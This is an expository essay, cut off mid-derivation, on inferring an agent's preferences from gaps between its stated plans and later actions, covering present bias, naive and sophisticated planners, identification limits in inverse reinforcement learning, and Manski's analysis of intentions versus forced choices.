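# Inferring an agent's preferences from gaps between its stated plans and its later actions

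## Why plans and actions come apart

People often say they will do one thing and then do another. They tell a survey that they expect to have a job next year and then do not have one, or they resolve to start saving next month and then spend the money. A stated plan is any report, made before acting, of what an agent will do or would choose, and a gap is a difference between that report and the later action. Economists and psychologists study gaps to learn what people want and how well they predict their own behavior. Researchers can make the same comparison for an AI agent, a program that writes out a plan and then takes steps on its own. A gap is easy to see but harder to explain, because very different causes can produce the same mismatch between plan and action.

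Suppose a woman says on Monday that she will go to the gym on Thursday evening, but stays at home instead. She may have twisted her ankle on Wednesday. The gap is then a belief-driven revision, because she learned something after stating the plan but still values exercise and rest as she did before. If nothing unexpected happened, an evening on the sofa may matter more to her now that she can have it immediately. That would be a preference-driven deviation, in which she values the same outcomes differently when acting than when planning, given the same information. The gap could also be a misprediction, if she thought the class took 45 minutes when it takes 90, or assumed she would have energy after work that she rarely has. Or she may have forgotten, which is an execution failure.

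On Thursday evening all four women are on the sofa. They differ in how they would answer further questions and in what happens in later weeks.

| Explanation | Asked on Monday about exactly the Thursday that came | Reminded of the plan on Thursday | Over many similar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-driven revision | She says she would stay at home | She stays at home | She goes about as often as she forecasts |
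| Preference-driven deviation | She chooses the gym | She stays at home | The gap returns without any news, and leans towards whatever is pleasant at once |
| Misprediction | Given the true facts, she says she would stay at home | She stays at home | She goes less often than she forecasts, until experience corrects her |
| Execution failure | She chooses the gym | She goes | The gap shrinks when something prompts her |

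More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Someone who does not foresee a change in their preferences both departs from their plan and wrongly predicts what they will do. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of research on decisions with consequences over time, lists why people underestimate their own procrastination as an open question. Possible reasons include failure to recognize how strongly they favor the present, overconfidence about the effort a task requires, and limited memory.

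### The notation

We can distinguish the explanations using four symbols from the economist Charles Manski. He used them in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989) to show that even the best possible forecasts of one's own behaviour will often fail. Here $s$ is what the agent knows when planning, and $z$ is what it learns between planning and acting. The action $y(s,z)$ equals 1 if the woman goes to the gym and 0 if she stays at home. $V(s,z)$ is the utility of going minus the utility of staying, once she knows both $s$ and $z$.

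Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. On Thursday the woman goes if $V(s,z)$ is above zero. On Monday she does not know $z$ yet, so if she had to commit herself then, she would decide by the average, $E[V(s,z)\mid s]$. Suppose she stays healthy with probability 0.9, in which case going is better by 3, and gets hurt with probability 0.1, in which case going is worse by 10. The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, so she plans to go. In one week out of ten she gets hurt and stays at home, which departs from her plan although she made no mistake and $V$ never changed.

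In these terms, a preference-driven deviation requires her to apply different functions on Monday and Thursday, with opposite signs for the same $s$ and $z$. Misprediction means that she had the wrong probabilities for $z$ or was wrong about her own $y(s,z)$. In an execution failure, her action differs from the option preferred under $V$ at the moment she acts.

### Strotz's question and time consistency

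In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) raised the problem of whether $V$ can change merely because time has passed. He imagined a person who chooses the best plan of consumption for a future period and is then free to reconsider it. Strotz asked whether the person will abide by the plan "even though his original expectations of future desires and means of consumption are verified", and concluded that in general he will not. The model left out risk, so new information could not explain a change of plan.

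People depart from their plans because of how they discount, or give less weight to, later pleasures. Strotz distinguished weights that depend on the calendar date from weights that depend on how far away the date is. If a person values champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches. A weight that depends on distance changes as the day gets closer. This second kind of weight can be written as $\lambda(t-\tau)$, where $t$ is the date of the pleasure and $\tau$ is today. As time passes, the old plan remains the best one only if the ratio between the weights of any two future dates stays the same. Strotz proved that this requires $\lambda(t)=k^t$, a constant rate of discount. With such a rate, someone who decides in 1956 how to split consumption between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same split in 1957. With any other discount curve, he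 will abandon his earlier plan even though he has learned nothing new and any change in his tastes was foreseeable.

An agent is time-consistent if, given the same information, it ranks its options the same way at every date. A constant discount rate guarantees this, but Ericson and Laibson point out that an agent could also discount at an uneven rate and still be consistent, provided that it keeps the same weight on each calendar date, as in the birthday example.

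### Present bias

Most economic work on inconsistent planning uses one particular curve, which puts all the unevenness at the present moment. Ericson and Laibson write total utility at date $t$ as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,[\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots]$$

Here $u_t$ is the pleasure or displeasure felt in period $t$, $\delta$ is a constant discount factor, and $\beta$ multiplies all future pleasure and displeasure. The agent is time-consistent if $\beta$ equals 1 and present-biased if $\beta$ is below 1.

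In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin write that virtually everyone, if asked on 1 February, would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but that when 1 April comes, most people are apt to put the job off. The formula yields this reversal if, for example, each hour counts as one unit of displeasure, with $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.8$.

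| Asked on | Weighted cost of 7 hours on 1 April | Weighted cost of 8 hours on 15 April | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 1 April |
| 1 April | 7 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 15 April |

In February, $\beta$ shrinks both costs by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how the person ranks them. In April, it shrinks only the later cost, so the ranking flips for any $\beta$ below 7/8, even though the person has learned nothing new since February.

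The same is true of exercise. Suppose it takes effort $c$ now and brings a health benefit $b$ later. Ericson and Laibson show that a present-biased agent wants to exercise tomorrow and rest today when $b > c > \beta b$. Outside that range, plan and action agree, so even a strongly biased agent will show no gap if the benefit is large enough or the effort small enough. The direction of the gap depends on when the pleasure comes. Someone with the same $\beta$ who loves the physical sensation of exercise would exercise too much.

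A low $\delta$ can't replace $\beta$, because impatience that is noticeable from one day to the next has to be concentrated on the present. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) gives the example of someone who cares just 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate, that person's weight on a day one year away would be $0.99^{365}$, or about 0.026, but nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year.

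### Naive and sophisticated agents

The formula specifies what the agent wants at each date, but not how it expects to behave later. Economists write $\hat\beta$ for the agent's belief about its own future $\beta$. A naive agent is unaware of its bias, so $\hat\beta=1$. A sophisticated agent knows its bias exactly, so $\hat\beta=\beta$. A partially naive agent expects some bias, but less than it has.

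A naive person and a sophisticated person, both with $\beta=0.8$, face the April job. On 1 February, both would commit to the seven hours if they could bind themselves, but on 1 April both put the job off. If asked in February what they *will* do, the naive person says that she will work on 1 April, while the sophisticated person correctly predicts that she will delay. A correct forecast therefore doesn't prove that someone's preferences are steady, and anyone looking for a preference-driven deviation has to know whether the stated plan was a prediction or a choice.

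Strotz had already described how each type behaves. A person who does not recognise the inconsistency becomes what he called a spendthrift, who keeps replacing one plan with another. A person who does recognise it may precommit by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this himself by having his annual salary paid over twelve months, although he could have taken it over nine and earned the interest. Where precommitment is impossible, such a person can plan consistently by choosing the best plan that she would actually follow. Her actions will then match her plans, even though her preferences shift as much as anyone's.

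Repetition does not seem to cure naivety reliably. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) observe that people predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow, and are wrong each time. Neither a time-consistent agent nor a sophisticated one would do that. The last column of the table of explanations should therefore be read with the qualification that experience corrects people's mistakes about the length of a gym class much more readily than their mistakes about themselves.

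### When hunger counts as information

A preference-driven deviation is still hard to define. A man might choose fruit on Monday as his snack for Thursday, then take chocolate on Thursday when he is hungry. In everyday speech, we would say his preference changed, but his hunger is also a fact about Thursday that he didn't know on Monday, much as a twisted ankle would be.

Ericson and Laibson define consistency by comparing preferences *state by state*: what the agent wants on Monday for each situation that Thursday may bring, against what it wants on Thursday in that situation. The state includes conditions inside the body as well as outside it, so the test is what the man would have chosen on Monday for a hungry Thursday. If he would have chosen chocolate, his valuation of food when hungry has not changed, and his hunger is a taste shock: a change in circumstances that alters how good an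 option is and that he could not foresee exactly. It belongs in $z$, and the switch is a belief-driven revision. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) also treats hunger as a state that the agent learns only when it is time to act. If he would have chosen fruit on Monday even for a hungry Thursday, but wants chocolate when that Thursday comes, then the valuation itself has changed.

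The description of the agent's circumstances, or state, has to exclude the date. If "it is now Thursday" counted as a circumstance, every reversal would count as a response to new information, and no agent could ever be inconsistent.

The description of a state does include the menu of available options. In some models of temptation that Ericson and Laibson review, resisting an option within reach takes effort. A woman who naps because the sofa is there may have thought on Monday that resisting would take more effort than it was worth if the sofa was there, while wishing that someone would take the sofa away. Her preferences for each state would then be the same on both occasions, so a move towards immediate pleasure is not enough to show that they changed.

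The man's answer on Monday may also be unreliable. He may say "fruit, even if I am hungry" because he has just eaten and cannot imagine the hunger. Economists call such mispredictions of future tastes projection bias, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that researchers sometimes confuse it with present bias. Their example is a shopper who keeps buying snacks in small packages although large ones are cheaper. She may be a sophisticated agent rationing herself, or she may equally predict on every visit to the shop that she will not want much at home.

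### Identification and the law of iterated expectations

Could we distinguish these cases with a longer record? A quantity is identified by a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. Suppose two women say every Monday that they will go to the gym on Thursday, and each goes 60 per cent of the time. For both, exercise brings a later benefit of 10 and a burden of 5 on an easy day, and six days in ten are easy.

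- Anna has no present bias, and a hard day costs her 12. Going is then worse by 2 and she stays at home, as she would have wanted on Monday.
- Beth has $\beta=0.7$, and a hard day costs her 8. On Monday she wants to go on hard days too, since 10 exceeds 8. On the day itself the benefit counts for only 7, and she stays at home.

Their records of plans and actions have the same pattern, so a thousand more weeks of records would not tell them apart. Asking them on Monday what they want to do on a hard day would. Identification therefore depends on the kind of data, not just the amount. In partial identification, the data narrow a preference only to a range. If an analyst knew Beth's costs and benefit, her going on easy days would show that $10\beta$ is above 5, and her staying at home on hard days would show that it is below 8. Her $\beta$ is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8, and these data cannot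 narrow it further.

New information does have to obey one rule, whatever its content. The law of iterated expectations holds that a well-informed forecast equals the average of the forecasts that will replace it. If $m$ is some part of $z$ that arrives before the rest,

$$P(y=1\mid s) = E\big[P(y=1\mid s,m)\mid s\big]$$

On Monday Anna puts her chance of going at 0.6. On Wednesday she finds out how heavy her Thursday will be. In half of all weeks it looks light and her forecast rises to 0.9, and in the other half it looks heavy and her forecast falls to 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. Any single revision may be large, but on Monday she should not expect to lower her forecast on average, because then she should have lowered it already. If her Wednesday forecasts averaged 0.45 over many independent weeks, the gap would come from Monday forecasts that were too high.

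The same law holds for the expected value of $V$ but not for yes-or-no choices. On Monday, Anna's expected $V$ is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. Because this is positive, over a hundred weeks she plans to go to the gym every Monday, but on the day she chooses to go only about sixty times. All her revisions are from the gym to the sofa, even though nothing is wrong with her preferences or forecasts.

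## What actions alone can and cannot reveal

Most records of behaviour contain no stated plans. A city records the day a driver paid her parking fine, but it doesn't ask when she planned to pay. If actions alone were enough to show what people want, there would be no need to ask about their plans.

A single action usually fits several combinations of belief and preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and can either call Bob's bet or fold. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may want money, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win. Suppose the loser pays the winner $100 if Alice calls, and folding counts as zero for her either way.

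| What Alice wants | Her chance of having the better hand | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 |
| To lose money to Bob | 0.2 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 |

She calls in both cases. If she had written down her estimated chance of winning beforehand, we could tell which she wanted. Manski argues for measuring people's expectations as well as their choices for this reason. We could also tell by watching her play a hand in which she could see Bob's cards. In other situations, though, even an unlimited record of actions does not determine the agent's preference.

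### The timing of a task

Researchers have sometimes treated lateness as a sign of present bias, for example by classifying people who choose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) asked whether completion dates can show present bias at all.

In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to complete one task. Each day she learns the net payoff $y$ of doing the task that day, then does it or waits. The payoff comes from the same distribution every day, whatever happened the day before. The analyst does not know this distribution, but does know the exact probability that she finishes on each day if she has not finished already, which real data can only approximate.

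She may wait because she is present-biased, but she may also wait because tomorrow could be a better day. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open the option value of waiting. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a parent has promised to take a child to a play and must go on one of five evenings. Depending on how busy work is, an evening at the play is worth anything from −1 to 1 to the parent, with every value equally likely. The parent has no present bias and no impatience, so waiting on evening $t$ is worth

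$$v_t = E[\max(y_{t+1}, v_{t+1})]$$

On the fourth evening, waiting means having to go on the fifth, which is worth 0 on average. So the parent goes if the fourth evening is worth more than 0, which happens half the time. On the third evening, waiting is worth 0.25 because the parent can still skip the fourth evening if it is bad, so the chance of going is only 0.375. That chance is 0.305 on the second evening and 0.258 on the first. The parent becomes more likely to go as the deadline approaches, just as a procrastinator might.

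Heidhues and Strack prove that this chance never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's $\beta$, $\delta$ and belief about her own $\beta$. They also prove a converse, which further limits what the analyst can infer. For any record in which the chance never falls, and any $\beta$ and $\delta$, some payoff distribution would lead a person with those preferences to produce exactly that record, provided she is either fully sophisticated or fully naive.

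A two-day example shows why. Cara and Dan each have to do a chore today or tomorrow, and each does it today half the time. Cara has no present bias, and her chore takes 2 or 4 units of effort with equal chance. Tomorrow's average is 3, so she does the chore today whenever it takes 2. Dan has $\beta=0.5$, so he gives tomorrow's effort half weight. If his chore took the same effort as Cara's, he would always wait, because tomorrow's 3 would count as 1.5. But if his chore takes 1 or 5 units with equal chance, he does it today whenever it takes 1. An analyst who knew how much effort the chores took could learn something about Cara's and Dan's preferences, but couldn't tell the two apart from the dates alone.

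The same thing can happen with more realistic numbers. Heidhues and Strack compare two people who have ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 surcharge. One has no present bias and the other has $\beta=0.7$, and they face different distributions of the daily hassle of paying. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than 1 per cent on every day.

Assuming the wrong shape for the payoff distribution can also bias the estimate of $\beta$. Suppose an analyst studies the parent with the theatre tickets and knows $\delta$ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes a normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution when the true one is uniform. Her best estimate of $\beta$ then falls between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on the shape she assumed and whether she took the parent to be naive, although the true value is 1. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that she would not detect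 the error in a finite sample.

Knowing how much waiting is worth to the person each day would help. An analyst could ask what she would pay to have someone else file her tax return at once. If she waits for the option value, the value of waiting has to drop quickly near the deadline, when few chances of a better day remain. If she waits because of present bias, it drops more slowly. In the theatre example, five evenings of such data are consistent with any $\beta$ from 0.82 to 1.28, even when the analyst knows $\delta$. Twenty evenings determine $\beta$ precisely if the analyst knows $\delta$, but an analyst who doesn't know it cannot rule out a $\beta$ of 0.84.

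A person who pays to restrict her own later choices, as Strotz did with his salary, also reveals that she expects she would otherwise depart from her plan. The absence of such a restriction proves little, because in Heidhues and Strack's model even a sophisticated person with severe present bias never wants an earlier deadline.

Econometricians sometimes add an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some observed circumstance affects a choice's later consequences but not its immediate value. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that such restrictions usually identify $\beta$ and $\delta$ for a sophisticated agent, but precise estimates are hard to get. They explain that exclusion restrictions poorly capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. A stated plan can directly record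 what the agent preferred before a reversal.

### Choices from several menus

Actions can still reveal inconsistency if we see the same person choose from several menus. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, study someone who makes one choice this week and another next week, possibly with different preferences. The analyst sees both choices but never the plan. In the naive model, the person takes the first step of the plan she likes best this week, unaware that she may not follow it next week.

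To see what refutes this model, suppose that on each of two weekends Maya books a trip to the coast or the mountains and decides what to do there when she arrives.

| Weekend | Available on the coast | Available in the mountains | Maya books | On arrival she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Walking, reading, casino | Walking, reading | The mountains | Walks |
| Second | Walking, reading | Walking, reading, casino | The coast | Walks |

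We don't know what Maya planned to do on either trip. Whatever she planned in the mountains on the first weekend, she preferred it to everything on the coast, including walking and reading there. On the second weekend she must have planned either to walk or to read on the coast, so the first booking implies that she preferred her mountain plan to her coast plan. The second booking implies the reverse, since both of her possible mountain plans were available that weekend and she chose the coast instead. No fixed ranking of plans is consistent with both bookings, so Maya is not naive in the model's sense.

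A group of observations refutes the naive model if every option that one of the person's first steps left open was ruled out by another first step in the group. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that only such a group can refute the model when no first step occurs twice in the data.

A sophisticated Maya could easily have made these bookings. She knows she will gamble if the casino is open and would rather not, so she books whichever place has no casino.

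Now suppose Maya books the coast on the first weekend and walks, then books the mountains on the second and reads. Each time she chooses the place with the open casino and stays out of it. A naive person could do this by planning to gamble and then preferring something else on arrival, but a sophisticated person could not. If Maya were sophisticated, she would know from walking on the coast when all three activities were available that she would also walk there on the second weekend. Her second booking would therefore show that she prefers reading in the mountains to walking on the coast. By the same reasoning, her first booking would show the opposite preference.

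Neither record is what Maya would produce if she were time-consistent, so her actions reveal inconsistency even though nobody asked for her plans. This inference assumes that her preferences and information were the same on both weekends. A forecast of rain on the coast before the first booking would explain the first record without inconsistency.

Household surveys usually contain only one spending path per person. Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed checking whether such a path satisfies the equations that hold at a sophisticated present-biased consumer's best choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this check is too lenient. Under some patterns of prices, every spending path passes, and a path can pass even if it is the consumer's worst choice among nearby alternatives. They acknowledge that an experimenter could ask people for a plan and let them revise it later, but consider such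 experiments hard to run and interpret.

### Inferring beliefs, tastes and discounting together

We can ask how probable each explanation is, instead of looking for patterns that refute a model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for an agent that walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The agent can choose between two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop.

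The agent discounts hyperbolically, which means that an outcome $d$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kd)$. A larger $k$ means a stronger preference for what is near. If $s$ now stands for the agent's position and $U$ for its undiscounted utility, the value of action $a$ is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + E\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next position and $a'$ is the action that the agent expects to take there. It chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha EU_{s,d}[a]}$. At $\alpha=0$ its choices are random, and as $\alpha$ grows it almost always takes the best option.

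When the agent acts, the delay $d$ is zero. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict the later action $a'$. The naive agent predicts it using a delay of $d+1$, as if its present weights would still apply when it gets there, while the sophisticated agent uses a delay of zero, which is the delay it will actually use when it chooses.

Suppose $k=1$, donuts are worth 6, and lunch at the café is worth 10. The road to the café passes a donut store after four steps and reaches the café two steps later. At the start, the discounted value of the donuts is 6/5 = 1.2 and that of the café is 10/7 = 1.43, so a naive agent sets out for the café. At the donut store, the donuts are worth 6 and the café only 10/3 = 3.33, so the agent goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and may take a longer road that avoids the store.

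To work backwards from a route, Evans and colleagues describe a possible agent by a bundle $\theta$ that contains its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its utilities, its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), $k$ and $\alpha$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each bundle after a sequence of actions:

$$P(\theta\mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ is how plausible the bundle was beforehand, and the likelihood $P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)$ is how probable it makes the actions.

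If an agent with accurate beliefs heads for the café and ends up in the donut store, it is either naive or acting very randomly. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the donuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts along the way. An agent that takes the long road may be avoiding the donuts, but if the noodle shop is closed, it may instead want noodles and not know that the shop is shut.

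Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments.

- In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it choose the café twice. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the route that ended in donuts, and avoidance of temptation as the best explanation for the detour.
- In the second, 71 people knew nothing about the agent's tastes or beliefs and wrote their own explanations. For both routes, people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the model this happens because a naive or sophisticated agent would take these routes only if its utilities fell within a narrow range.
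- In the third, 50 people saw an agent eat donuts twice and go to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought so too. A model without time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred donuts and dismissed the café visit as noise.

The 54 per cent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Agreement between a model and human observers shows that the model captures roughly how people reason about others, but not that either is right, since nobody in these experiments had access to a real agent's preferences.

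### Separating goals from irrationality

Evans and colleagues allow only a few kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without such limits. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation cannot help. Even then, for any behaviour and any $R$, some planner produces that behaviour from that $R$.

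Take someone who smokes every day. These three pairs all fit everything that she does:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants every cigarette |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She gets every choice wrong |
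| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

We would normally reject such accounts as contrived and look for the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that these three are about as simple as any pair can be. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three. A few lines can also reverse the sign of both planner and reward. So the theory that she wants to be healthy and often gives in to temptation is about as simple as the theory that she wants the exact opposite and plans in the exact opposite way.

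The model of Evans and colleagues would have the same problem if they let $\alpha$ be negative. The agent's choices depend on $\alpha$ multiplied by expected utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. They avoid this by assuming that the agent is not trying to fail. This assumption is reasonable, but they could not have learned it from the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think that people must share many of them because people often agree about what others want.

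One objection to the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so the true pair could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has satisfactorily defined which languages are reasonable.

They also only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the three contrived ones. Their reason is that it must include a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But if human behaviour comes from a compact planner and a compact reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them both. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the contrived ones, but simplicity still would not favour it over them or over its own mirror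 image.

Another objection is that the same argument would make the laws of physics unknowable, a conclusion nobody draws. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a trivial law that replays a history stored in the initial conditions would fit the events equally well. I find this objection less convincing for preferences, because someone who only wants to predict behaviour can use any pair that fits, whereas someone who wants to help the smoker has to know whether she would like to quit.

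A few normative assumptions may be enough in practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope, and evidence about how an agent reaches its choices can also help. If Alice's poker strategy were a program, we could check whether it calls when her chance of winning is above or below one half, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. But restricting the planner does not always make the inference possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount at an uneven rate, as people seem to. They found that behaviour alone generally does not determine enough of $R$ to identify the best policy by the agent's own reward.

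### What a recorded plan adds

Evans and colleagues used only actions, but their method extends naturally to stated plans. If $m$ is what the agent said before setting out, then

$$P(\theta\mid m,a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(m\mid\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta,m)$$

If stating the plan does not affect what the agent does, the last factor is the existing likelihood. The new factor, $P(m\mid\theta)$, is useful because a naive agent compares options at different delays when it plans and when it acts. In the example with $k=1$, the agent compares donuts and the café at a delay of four steps when it plans, and at zero when it reaches the donut store.

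If we ignore noise, buying the donuts shows only that the agent values the café less than three times as much as the donuts. It might well like the donuts better. If it had said at the start that it would eat at the café, we would also know that it values the café at least 1.4 times as much as the donuts. If $k$ were zero, the agent would make that plan only if it valued the café more than the donuts, and it would buy the donuts only if it valued them more. So without noise, new information or a false belief, the plan and the action together rule out an agent that does not discount.

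We can also use the plan to choose between explanations that the route leaves open. Suppose that, after the agent walks to the farther donut store, we think there is a 75 per cent chance that it is a donut lover who doesn't know about the nearer store and a 25 per cent chance that it is the naive agent above. With $\alpha=10$, the naive agent would name the café as its destination 91 per cent of the time. We assume the donut lover would do so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the agent is naive then rises to about 86 per cent if it named the café and falls to about 3 per cent if it named the donut store.

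A sophisticated agent that has to take the same road would predict that it will stop for donuts, just as the sophisticated person with the April job predicted her delay. It would name the café only if asked to commit itself. The formula for $P(m\mid\theta)$ therefore depends on whether the agent was asked to predict its action or to commit to one.

Inferring preferences from stated plans also depends on the agent reporting those plans sincerely. A report is itself behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived planners can reproduce it as easily as any other behaviour. A recorded plan narrows the possible preferences only if we assume some connection between what the agent says and what it wants.

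## What to ask beforehand, and how large a gap to expect

An honest person may give opposite answers to two similar-sounding questions about her plans. Before an election, some pollsters ask people whom they expect to vote for, and others ask whom they would vote for today. Manski points out that the first question calls for a prediction, while the second calls for a decision based on what the voter knows so far. If a candidate is about to have a medical examination, a voter could choose that candidate today and still expect to vote for the rival.

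Researchers can ask a person four kinds of question about a later action. They can ask her to predict, yes or no, whether she will take it, which survey researchers call an intention. They can also ask what she would choose if she had to commit now (a forced choice), how likely she is to take the action (a probability forecast), or what she will do in each situation she may meet (a contingent plan).

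### One snack, four answers

Strack and Taubinsky give an example in which the kind of question matters. Suppose Ella will eat either a healthy or an unhealthy snack next Thursday. With probability 0.8 she will feel normal, and the unhealthy snack will be better by 1. With probability 0.2 she will have overeaten and crave something light, and the unhealthy snack will be worse by 5. She knows these numbers but not which kind of day Thursday will be.

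If she had to choose now, she would weigh 0.8 × 1 against 0.2 × 5. The unhealthy snack is worse by 0.2 on average, so she would choose the healthy one. But if someone asks her what she will eat, she should say the unhealthy one, because there is an 80% chance she will want it on Thursday.

| Question | Ella's answer | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: "Which snack will you eat on Thursday?" | The unhealthy one | Which snack she will prefer on most Thursdays |
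| Forced choice: "Which would you pick for Thursday if you had to settle it now?" | The healthy one | Which snack is better for her on average |
| Probability forecast: "What is the chance that you will eat the unhealthy one?" | 80 per cent | How often she will prefer the unhealthy one |
| Contingent plan: "Which will you eat if you feel normal, and which if you have overeaten?" | The unhealthy one if normal, the healthy one if not | Which snack she prefers in each situation |

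A researcher who recorded only the forced choice would see a woman who chooses healthy food in advance and abandons it four times out of five. If the researcher recorded only her intention, she would seem to keep to her plan four times out of five. The two records differ even though her preferences never change and all her answers are correct.

A whole population can look weak-willed in this way. Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 62 per cent of people already know how they will feel on the day and the other 38 per cent are in Ella's position. About half of the whole population then chooses the healthy snack in advance and a fifth chooses it on the day, roughly the shares that Read and van Leeuwen found in an experiment.

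### Median and mean

Manski's notation gives the general rule. Here $V(s,z)$ is the utility of the unhealthy snack minus that of the healthy one, so Ella's chance of eating the unhealthy snack, given what she knows now, is $P(V>0\mid s)$. If a wrong "yes" is as bad as a wrong "no", her best prediction is whichever action is more likely. Leaving ties aside, she therefore predicts the unhealthy snack when

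$$P(V>0\mid s)>\tfrac12, \quad\text{which means}\quad \text{median}(V\mid s)>0.$$

The median is the middle value of $V$, with half of the probability on either side. In a forced choice she maximises expected utility, so she picks the unhealthy snack when

$$E[V\mid s]>0.$$

An intention reveals the sign of the median of $V$, and a forced choice reveals the sign of its mean. In Ella's case the median is +1 but the mean is −0.2, because the rarer situation matters much more to her than the common one. If the unhealthy snack were worse by only 3 after overeating, the mean would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and she would choose that snack in advance too. Her prediction would stay the same, since it depends on how often she would prefer each snack, not on how much she would mind being wrong.

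We can learn more from an agent's prediction and her commitment together than from either alone. Suppose we do not know Ella's utilities, but she gives an 80 per cent chance of eating the unhealthy snack and still picks the healthy one when she has to commit herself. If there are only two kinds of day, with a gain of $a$ from the unhealthy snack on normal days and a loss of $b$ on the others, then $0.8a<0.2b$, so the loss must be more than four times the gain.

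Manski prefers intentions to forced choices for predicting behaviour. An intention is informative even if the researcher knows nothing about how people make decisions, but a forced choice predicts the later action only if the researcher knows how the mean of $V$ relates to its median. For learning what people want, he considers the two questions complementary.

A contingent plan removes the difference between them. Once the question describes the situation completely, $V$ has a single value, so its median and mean are equal. A time-consistent person must then give the same answer to "what will you do?" and "what would you choose?" Present-biased Beth, from the gym example, may answer differently. If she knows her bias, she will say that on a hard Thursday she would choose to go but will not go. Because the situation is fixed, new information cannot explain the difference, so she either foresees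 that her preference will shift or expects to forget the plan or otherwise fail to carry it out. A naive Beth would answer "go" to both questions, so asking both reveals only the deviations that people foresee.

Contingent plans quickly become too long to ask for in full. Ten circumstances that can each turn out one of two ways make 1,024 situations, and nobody will answer that many questions. A researcher has to pick the few circumstances most likely to change the decision. The rest stay uncertain, so the median and mean of $V$ can again have different signs.

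### The largest gap a faultless forecaster can show

Manski asked how well intentions could predict behaviour in the best case. His ideal respondent knows how she would act in every situation and the true probability of each one, which economists call having rational expectations. She answers "yes" only if her chance of acting is at least one half, and "no" only if it is at most one half. Averaging over everyone who gave the same answer leads to

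$$P(y=1\mid\text{no})\;\le\;\tfrac12\;\le\;P(y=1\mid\text{yes}).$$

Best-case respondents who say yes act at least half the time, and those who say no act at most half the time. Knowing a respondent's age or sex does not narrow these limits.

Now let $q$ be the share of people who say yes. The share of the whole population that acts is

$$P(y=1)=q\,P(y=1\mid\text{yes})+(1-q)\,P(y=1\mid\text{no}).$$

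This is smallest if people who say yes act only half the time and the others never act, which makes it $q/2$. It is largest if people who say yes always act and the others do so half the time, which makes it $q+(1-q)/2$. So

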